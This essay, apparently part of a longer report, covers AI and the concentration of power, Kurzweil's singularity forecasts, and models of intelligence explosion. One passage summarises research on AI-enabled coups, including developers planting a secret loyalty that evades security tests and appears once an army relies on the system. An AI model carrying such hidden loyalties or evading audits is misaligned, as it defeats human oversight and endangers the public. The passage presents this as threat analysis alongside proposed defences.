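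Human-level AI seems sufficient for the relative case, since the pressure to stop checking AI's work comes from cost and speed. Small signs of this had already appeared at Anthropic by August 2026, when staff could not read everything their AI agents produced. The absolute case is harder to believe without superintelligence, because AI systems would have to control wealth of their own and human owners would have to let them. Owners about as clever as their machines, with the law on their side, would have the motive and the means to stop this. So human-level AI seems more likely to shift power from most people to a few people than from people to machines.

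Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure the process, such as the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. These measures would be useful early warnings because they could change long before anyone lost the right to vote.

### Seizing power without human supporters

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. These people can refuse, leak the plan or change sides, which is one reason why coups fail. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three dangers:

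- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- People who develop AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden through security tests and appear only after an army had come to rely on the system.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

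Of these dangers, only exclusive access clearly requires superhuman AI. It is also the one most closely tied to an intelligence explosion, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, and they treat the automation of state functions as a separate, slower threat. If AI improves steadily and spreads to many companies and countries, a group with a small lead will find it much harder to overpower the rest.

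A government that wants to replace its staff with loyal AI needs systems only about as good as the people they replace. Human-level AI could take over from censors, intelligence analysts and prosecutors fairly soon after it arrived. Soldiers are harder to replace because their work requires a physical presence, for example at the gates of parliament. Armed drones could do part of that work, but a government that still needed thousands of human soldiers would have to worry about their loyalty.

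A coup would require AI to spread only through the army, the police and a few ministries, not the whole economy. It could therefore happen while most people still had jobs, and would take days instead of decades. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check it for secret loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems. These measures seem worthwhile, but some of the leaders who would have to adopt them are the people they are meant to restrain.

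In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the number to stay at about two, but gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more if AI progress was rapid. Because the rapid scenario goes beyond human-level AI, 25% is probably too high for AI that only matches people. Panelists' reasons for higher numbers included surveillance and censorship, neither of which needs superintelligence.

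### How similar was the Industrial Revolution?

Industrialisation transformed politics without making anyone more intelligent. The political scientist Boix attributes this transformation to rising living standards and changes in where people lived and what work they did. Workers who had been scattered across the countryside now lived close together in cities, where they could organise.

Political change in Britain took much longer than building factories. James Watt began selling his improved steam engines in the 1770s. The first large reform of the vote came in 1832, under the prime minister Earl Grey, who reportedly said that the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Nearly all men could vote from 1918, but women could vote on equal terms only from 1928, about 150 years after Watt's engines. If human-level AI arrived in 2040 and politics changed at that speed, very little would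 have happened by 2050.

The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that a technology can redistribute power without superhuman minds, but it is not evidence that ordinary people will gain power again. Industrial machines needed operators, and the new industries eventually made educated workers more valuable. Human-level AI would be able to operate the machines as well, so it could make workers less valuable.

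People could also lose rights much faster than they won them. Winning the vote took generations of campaigning, but a government can abolish it in weeks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that property rights and human rights have sometimes disappeared within a few years, even when governments still depended on people.

### Would votes, institutions and new jobs protect people?

Ordinary people would not lose their votes or their property just because AI could do their jobs. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Dependence on natural resources seems to do much less harm where democratic institutions are already strong. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and still is.

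These examples are reassuring about the first decade or two, but less so about the long run. Pensioners live in countries where other people work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and most Norwegians of working age have jobs. No country has yet shown that democracy can survive when the state hardly needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service. People would also have to agree on how to share the income. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 48% of the public and 37% of economists supported a universal basic income.

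Wealth inequality alone probably wouldn't end democracy. Economists forecast that if AI progress is rapid, the richest tenth will hold 80% of wealth, the same share as in 1939, when the United States had elections and was expanding its welfare state. But ordinary people had leverage in 1939 that human-level AI could weaken, because workers could strike and the government was about to need millions of soldiers.

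Another objection is that people will notice what is happening and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes things worse, with no serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to form movements, and countries to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds. This is a fair criticism, and American voters' support for limits on data centres in November 2026 is an early example of such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect competition to defeat it, since companies and countries that refuse AI may fall behind those that use it. This argument is more convincing for companies, which can go bankrupt, than for large countries, which can survive for a long time while being somewhat less efficient.

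But resistance would not necessarily prevent a transition. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that results from people expecting advanced AI. Just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money, people who expected to lose their jobs or influence permanently might start a major political conflict before AI could replace them. In that case, a transition might not require human-level AI.

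Economists are most confident that people will find new work. Even if AI progress is rapid, they expect most American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, and Karger and colleagues report that AI accounts for only about half of the forecast fall in participation, or roughly 10 million jobs. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others. But human-level AI could do nearly all new cognitive work too, so new jobs for people would have to be mostly physical or depend on customers preferring a human. There could be many such jobs, and they would give workers some bargaining power. They would still do little to prevent a coup, because soldiers and officials are a small part of the workforce, and a government could replace them with AI while everyone else stayed employed.

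### How important do forecasters expect AI to be?

LEAP's panelists have twice estimated how much AI will have affected society by the end of 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies roughly as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions and examples. The Forecasting Research Institute published the newer forecasts, from April and May 2026.

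| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10: epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

On average, the experts give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2040 (levels 9 and 10 combined), up from 32% in the summer of 2025. The superforecasters' figure is 31.5%, and they raised their forecasts more than the experts did between the two surveys. Murphy and colleagues consider the question inherently subjective and do not plan to resolve it, so the forecasts cannot be scored.

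The 35% is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the same panel's median answers. Some of the difference may arise because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. It could also mean that many panelists think AI can transform society before most of them would call it AGI.

The panel's implied chance of AGI for 2050 is about 40%, 20 percentage points higher than for 2039. The chance of reaching level 9 or 10 would be about 45% in 2050 if it rose by half as much over the same period, and 55% if it rose by the full 20 points.

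The chance of a socio-political transition could be lower, because the scale covers every kind of impact. AI that cured most diseases might reach level 9 while leaving governments much as they are. The economists' forecasts also fall well short of the threshold for labour income, with labour's share at 45% in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. But the panel answered before the advances of autumn 2026, and its dates for AGI are probably about ten years too late. Adjusted in both directions, the panel's answers suggest roughly an even chance of a socio-political transition by 2050.

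## Does Kurzweil's case for a singularity in 2045 hold up?

Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on the price of computers, whereas most forecasters of human-level AI start from what recent AI systems can do. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2005 he dated the Singularity to 2045. He has kept both dates since, so there is now a fair amount of evidence to check them against.

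### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave two reasons why technology improves faster and faster. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, as when they design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. And as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it. Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

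Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology levels off along a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, as a rabbit population does when it runs out of grass. But he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one is exhausted. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which used five successive technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The computing power that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

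The doublings in this record get closer together, which Kurzweil explains in his equations by assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially. If spending stayed constant, the equations would produce ordinary exponential growth. His assumption makes the result a double exponential, which Ord gives as an example of explosive growth without a mathematical singularity. Spending can't keep growing much faster than the world economy, so this source of acceleration should weaken in the 2030s.

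Kurzweil's Singularity is therefore quite different from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves, but he treats this as the way an old trend continues once people are too slow to sustain it. His curve has no sudden bend when AI reaches human level, and he expects the Singularity 16 years later. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still expects growth to stay finite, and uses "singularity" for the time when people connect their brains to computers and become millions of times more intelligent.

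### From the price of computing to two dates

To turn a trend in computing into a date for AI, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he used

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, rounded this to 10^16 for a machine that does what the brain does, and allowed up to 10^19 for one that simulates every neuron in detail. Even a large error in these figures would not undermine the argument, because a factor of 1,000 is only about ten doublings, or ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every year.

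Kurzweil based his date of 2029 on forecasts for both hardware and software. He expected a personal computer to match the brain's computing power by about 2020. He also expected brain scans to become detailed enough for researchers to work out how each region operates, which would give them effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With both, he predicted, computers would pass the Turing test by 2029.

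The calculation for 2045 uses hardware alone:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so adds 10^26 calculations a second each year. This equals the capacity of ten billion human brains.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations a second. The same trillion dollars now adds 10^35, which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

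Kurzweil considered the second change profound enough to call it the Singularity. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that he did not explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

The date of 2045 also depended from the start on computing power per dollar growing much faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil had observed. To get from 10^17 to 10^26 in at most 15 years, it would have to double 30 times, or once every six months. Kurzweil mentions that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the starting figure to 10^20, but even then it would have to double every nine months.

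### Has computing kept up?

Growth has been slower. Kurzweil reports that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, which is a doubling about every 16 months. Under his projection, $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations a second in 2023. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, even the best machine in his own data for that year fell short by a factor of about 100.

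Kurzweil's published series ends in 2023. The table extends it at two rates, his doubling every 16 months and the slower long-run growth of 1.5-fold a year that Google DeepMind's researchers give.

| What $1,000 buys | Kurzweil's date in 2005 | If it doubles every 16 months | If it grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computing power of one brain (10^16) | About 2020 | 2032 | 2034 |
| The computing power of all human brains (10^26) | Mid-2040s | 2076 | 2091 |

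The delay hardly matters for Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, because AI companies don't run their models on $1,000 computers. A data centre can make up for a hundredfold shortfall by using $100,000 worth of chips.

Even if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, $1,000 will buy about 10^19 calculations a second in 2045, and *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10^15 to 10^16 as much more likely. At 10^19, spending a trillion dollars a year would add 100 times the capacity of all human brains, far short of the billion times Kurzweil forecasts. Spending more could not close the gap, because it would take $10^19 a year, or about 80,000 times the present output of the world economy.

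### Did history speed up, or do people remember recent events better?

Kurzweil believes the acceleration began long before computers. *The Singularity Is Near* includes charts of milestones from the first living cells to the personal computer, taken from 15 lists by sources such as Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The physicist Theodore Modis had merged lists like these into 28 "canonical milestones". The charts plot each milestone by how long ago it happened and how much time passed before the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line.

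Most of the lists came from people with no interest in a singularity, so it would be unfair to accuse Kurzweil of picking events to fit his curve. But the line may be straight because people generally remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. On a straight line, each gap between milestones is roughly a fixed share of the time left until the present. If that share is half, the milestones fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and they crowd together without limit as they approach today. A scholar in 1500 with the same bias toward recent events could have drawn a similar line that ended in 1500.

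Modis himself rejects Kurzweil's conclusion, in a series of critiques that began with *The Singularity Myth* (2006). In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he gives the argument he considers simplest, that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. By his estimate, a process has reached at most about 13% of its final level when its growth starts to look explosive. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he put the peak rate of change at around 1990. But *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits the same milestones to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. If an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola can all describe 28 points, we can't infer much from those points about what comes next.

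In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis at least makes predictions that people can check. He notes that the exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The S-curve puts the next one at about 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones count somewhat against Kurzweil, but that depends on who decides what a milestone is, and someone else might have accepted the smartphone or gene editing.

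American productivity is a less subjective measure. *Halfway to the Singularity* calculates that it grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984, but only 73% between 1985 and 2019. It also grew more slowly from 2005 to 2019 than in the previous 15 years. Computing did improve exponentially for more than a century, but these figures give no sign that technology as a whole was accelerating before the recent advances in AI.

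### Does computing power produce intelligence?

A computer as fast as the brain would still need suitable software to reach human-level intelligence. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001, calling hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His critics doubted that the software would be ready as soon as he predicted.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott disputed Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Goertzel was interested in a route to human-level AI that did not depend on copying the brain, using software that modifies itself and learns language in virtual worlds.

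Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the objection in 2011, in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain by then would require neuroscience to speed up massively, and they saw no reason to expect that.

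Kurzweil had already answered much of this. In the 2005 book, he argued that the brain is less complicated than it looks, because many of its details are random and its regions repeat the same patterns. A few pages of equations can describe a speech-recognition program, even though it runs on a chip with a vast number of transistors, and he thought the same would be true of a brain region. He also denied that software improves slowly, using speech recognition as his example in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. In 1985, a $5,000 program knew 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training, whereas a far better one later cost $50.

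Allen and Greaves were right about the brain. Nobody has a complete working model of one, and today's leading AI systems did not come from brain scans. But the argument fails at its third step, because researchers built very capable software without understanding the brain, by training large neural networks on text and then on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Goertzel's point that AI could succeed without copying the brain has held up better than Kurzweil's preferred method.

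Kurzweil also deserves some credit. Besides brain scanning, his 2001 essay described neural networks that would learn to read in the 2010s and then go through all the world's literature, which is close to how companies now train language models. Hardware also mattered a great deal. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, told Kurzweil in 1964 that adding layers would make such networks much more powerful, but computers were then far too slow to take advantage of this. Kurzweil calculates that computing power per dollar grew 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. By 2016, networks with many layers worked very well.

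More computing power made old ideas practical and let researchers test new ones quickly. Hardware and software therefore progressed together more closely than Allen and Greaves expected, though computing power didn't produce intelligence by itself.

### How good is Kurzweil's forecasting record?

Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong have scored many of the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. *Halfway to the Singularity* summarises their results.

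| Predictions for | Number scored | True | False | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (scored in 2012) | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 2019 (scored in 2020) | 105 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

A score of 42% is better than it sounds, because many of the predictions were specific and not obvious in 1999, such as that people would buy most of their music, books and games without a physical copy. Many of those that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. Kurzweil was usually right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed, and his predictions for the more distant date were less accurate. His errors were larger when a prediction depended on what people would accept as well as on what engineers could build. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used the same 1999 forecasts as one of five case studies and drew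 the general lesson that people who predict AI should be less certain.

On AI itself, however, he has done better than most experts. In 1999, when he predicted human-level AI by 2029, many observers thought no machine would ever pass the Turing test. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it was later as early as 2026.

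### Human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil has made two claims about 2029. The more modest one is that a machine will pass the Turing test. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. He will probably win if somebody makes a serious attempt, but companies have little commercial reason to build a machine that pretends to be less capable than it is. It would have to do so to pass, since a contestant who instantly solved any mathematics problem would obviously not be human.

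Kurzweil's bolder claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, this includes plumbing and surgery, and it is very probably wrong. Human-level AI, which covers only cognitive work, is more likely by then. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, or by 2029 if their dates are ten years too late. The shortest forecasts from November 2026 would justify a somewhat higher estimate for 2029, perhaps one in three. If Kurzweil is off by his usual margin, human-level AI would arrive a few years after his date, in the early or mid-2030s, which would still be remarkably close for a prediction made in 1999.

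### A singularity in 2045

The case for 2045 is much weaker. The hardware calculation behind it is on course to be off by a factor of ten million, and Kurzweil has in effect changed what he means by the Singularity. In 2005 he meant that machines created in a single year would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence. His 2024 book keeps the date but describes people extending their own minds "many millions-fold" by linking their brains to computers.

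That makes neuroscience essential again, and Allen and Greaves's doubts about it are more convincing here than they were for AI. Researchers could build AI without understanding the brain, but they would have to know a good deal about it to connect it to a computer. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that the connection would need between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels. Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, had about a thousand electrodes. Surgeons would also need years of trials to show that larger devices were safe, and healthy people would have to want them, which is the kind of question on which Kurzweil's record is poor.

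Human-level AI could still bring about a socio-political transition by 2045 that deserves to be called a singularity, even without brain implants. Kurzweil's date would then look impressive, though neither his calculation nor his predicted merger of humans and machines would explain why it was right.

It is also possible that AI systems far better than human scientists will speed up work on chips and brain implants enough for the original forecast to come true. But computing power per dollar would have to double about every six months until 2045, more than twice as fast as it has since 2005. Kurzweil presented the Singularity as the result of a smooth trend already under way. That trend is now so far behind schedule that his version of 2045 needs something much more like Good's intelligence explosion.

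## How would self-improving AI produce an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and that the new machine could then do the same. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Self-improving AI might not produce an intelligence explosion. Each machine could be 1% better than the one before and take ten years to build, which fits both steps of the argument but is slower than today's progress. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that there may be no explosion if good ideas become harder to find. The argument therefore needs an account of how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

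### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in a form that makes its assumptions easier to examine. He used three premises:

- People will create AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
- If that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after. Chalmers suggested a system at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

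He used "soon after" to mean within decades, and he allowed centuries for the first premise to come true. He also assumed that no disaster or deliberate decision would stop the process.

Chalmers gave two main reasons to accept the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do so much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

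The second premise depends on how people create human-level AI. Developers can nearly always improve a computer program or a learning algorithm after it first works, but some methods have no obvious next step. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that it produces geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point improving an emulation makes it more accurate but not more intelligent. Companies produce today's AI by training neural networks, a method they have already improved many times, so this premise looks fairly safe.

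The third premise is Good's argument. Chalmers identified its most important assumption, which he called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where such a number makes sense. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines' intelligence levels off at about 21% above that of the first.

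Even if the thesis is true, the process could be slow. At two years per generation, 49 generations take 98 years, and at one month each they take just over four years. Chalmers expected the later steps to be quick because the machines doing the design work would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought speed into the argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom's model is

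rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making a system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount.

People supply nearly all the effort at first. At a point that Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the system itself begins to supply most of it, so the effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent. If effort is proportional to intelligence, the outcome depends on recalcitrance:

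- If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only makes up for the extra difficulty, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom considered three possible speeds for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. We can't predict the speed from the ratio alone, because Bostrom gave no way to measure intelligence and no rule for how recalcitrance changes. Later researchers built models meant to supply both.

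### The growth equation

Economists have long studied how research gets harder as a field matures, and recent models of self-improving AI borrow one of their equations. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain technological progress by human researchers. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.
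- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A is rising.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. At 0.6, twice as many make only 52% more progress.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers achieves the same percentage improvement every year. At 0.4, their percentage improvement falls by 24% each time A doubles.

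As long as people do all the research, better AI software does not create more researchers. A workforce of fixed size therefore makes smaller and smaller percentage gains, and it would have to grow to keep progress at the same rate.

This changes if AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers, and suppose that it stays the same. The amount of labour is then computing power multiplied by software efficiency, or L = C·A, and the equation becomes

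dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better software now speeds up progress by adding researchers (λ) and slows it down by using up the easier ideas (β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β, are above 1.

For example, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, so that r is 1.5. When software efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers. The extra researchers make progress 52% faster, but ideas also become harder to find, which makes it 24% slower. Overall, progress is 15% faster (1.52 × 0.76 ≈ 1.15), so the next doubling takes about 13% less time than the last.

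If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75. The harder ideas slow progress by 43%, which more than cancels the effect of the extra researchers, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The difference soon becomes very large, as the table shows for a process whose first doubling takes six months.

| λ and β | r | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | Time to become about a million times as efficient |
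|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.75 | 10 years | 50 years |

In the top row, the equation reaches infinity after 3.9 years.

Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β, as here, but Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β. The top row has an r of 1.5 by the first definition and 1.2 by the second, and the bottom row has 0.75 and 0.8. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, so a reader could easily compare values of r from two papers without noticing that they measure different things.

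Although people use the model to study intelligence explosions, no AI in it has to become more intelligent. The number of researchers grows, but their quality can stay the same. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and treats it as roughly a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Smarter successors could matter a lot because, as Chan and colleagues note, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

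### What r leaves out

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, instead of 13% less.

Even with 13%, the acceleration takes a while to become dramatic. Progress reaches twelve times its starting pace, enough to fit three years of progress into three months, after about 18 doublings. In the example, that takes roughly three and a half years and leaves the software about 250,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. If the laws of physics or the nature of the problem allowed only a thousandfold improvement, progress would never exceed four times its starting pace.

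On the other hand, an r below 1 doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because automation could begin with a large jump in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the jump could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that allowed up to a working day. If expert-level AI researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, then OpenAI could run

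10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million of them

Chan and colleagues think this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. But leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so even the low end would be a huge increase.

Suppose that such a jump makes progress twelve times as fast and that r is only 0.75. Progress then starts slowing immediately. But if software efficiency had been doubling every six months before the jump, the next ten doublings take about ten months instead of five years. After those doublings, progress is still three times as fast as before the jump, and it takes about two more years to fall back to its old pace. That would count as a brief intelligence explosion, lasting most of the first year.

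*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers three factors: the initial speed-up, the returns to further research (r), and how far software is from its limits. A sudden twelvefold speed-up is probably too high an estimate, because AI is taking over research one task at a time, which would spread the increase over years, and 20 million AI researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. Even so, a low r does not by itself rule out dramatic progress, because the initial speed-up also matters.

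### How long does each round take?

The growth equation describes a smooth process, but companies develop AI in rounds. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The sound rises in steps, even though it seems continuous, because each increase has to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. The steps in AI development are much longer. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more.

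Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*, and argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth can reach infinity. A series based on Ray Solomonoff's work shows why. Suppose that AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

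2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and at the end of them computers are infinitely fast.

Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion. Each generation of researchers thinks faster than the last, but its ideas need not be better than the first generation's.

In an August 2026 paper, Ord proves that a process of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the sum of the improvements grows without limit. Solomonoff's series meets both conditions. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail the first, because they shrink towards zero so slowly that their sum eventually passes any number.

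The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little here. If infinitely many rounds fit into a year, AI could reach infinity by improving by the same small amount in each. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number can take place before any given date, so AI can't reach infinity by then, even if each new system is a billion times better than the last.

In practice, each round surely has some minimum length, because a new model needs time to train and a new chip needs time to manufacture. If no round in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Computers never become infinitely fast, but from then on they get more than 4,000 times faster every year. If the minimum is six months, they get only four times faster every year, which is about how fast the computing power used in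 the largest AI training runs has grown for the last decade. So the minimum length of a round could determine whether there is an explosion or something close to the present trend.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

Ord's example of growth that overtakes every exponential but stays finite is the equation

dA/dt = kA · log A

where k is a constant. A might be the number of AI researchers. Each one contributes to progress, and contributes slightly more when there are many others to learn from, which accounts for the factor log A. The solution is *double-exponential growth*, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every two years, then A is 100 after two years, 10,000 after four, 100 million after six and 10 million billion after eight.

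Double-exponential growth looks like a rare exception in continuous models of progress. The equation dA/dt = A log A produces it, but replacing A log A with A^1.001 makes the curve reach infinity in finite time. If progress instead happens in rounds with a minimum length, double-exponential growth is the normal result of strongly increasing returns. For example, adding A² in every round produces double-exponential growth, while under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in finite time.

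Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion might plausibly go through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and AI improves exponentially, as it has in recent years.
2. AI takes over more of the research, and the generation time falls. Growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate than before.
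4. Improvements become harder to find as AI approaches some limit, and progress levels off.

The limit of an intelligence explosion might be well below the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. The best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best possible AI of some other kind, and better design will not supply information missing from the training data. Two explosions with different starting points could therefore end at different levels of intelligence.

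This seems much more realistic than a curve that shoots up to infinity, but even a permanent tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would give society only a year to adjust to each decade of AI progress. People living through phase two might also be unable to tell it from the start of a true mathematical singularity. A curve whose monthly growth rate rises steadily, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, never reaches infinity, but many observers would conclude that AI improving at those rates was heading there. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. That would be useful because a falling generation time may be easier to recognise than a change in intelligence, which is hard to measure.

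### Software, chips and the whole economy

The minimum length of a round depends on what AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) analyses three feedback loops and the time lags in each. Speeds differ between software, chip design and the wider economy, a division similar to the paper's.

| Loop | How AI speeds up its own progress | Time for one round |
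|---|---|---|
| Software | AI finds better algorithms, training methods and tools, which developers use to build the next AI | From seconds for a small change to months for a newly trained model |
| Chip design | AI designs better chips or better ways to manufacture them | Usually years, and perhaps decades for a new generation of chip-making machines |
| Whole economy | AI produces more goods or revenue, which pay for more chips and data | Probably years, since companies have to earn the money and then build the data centres |

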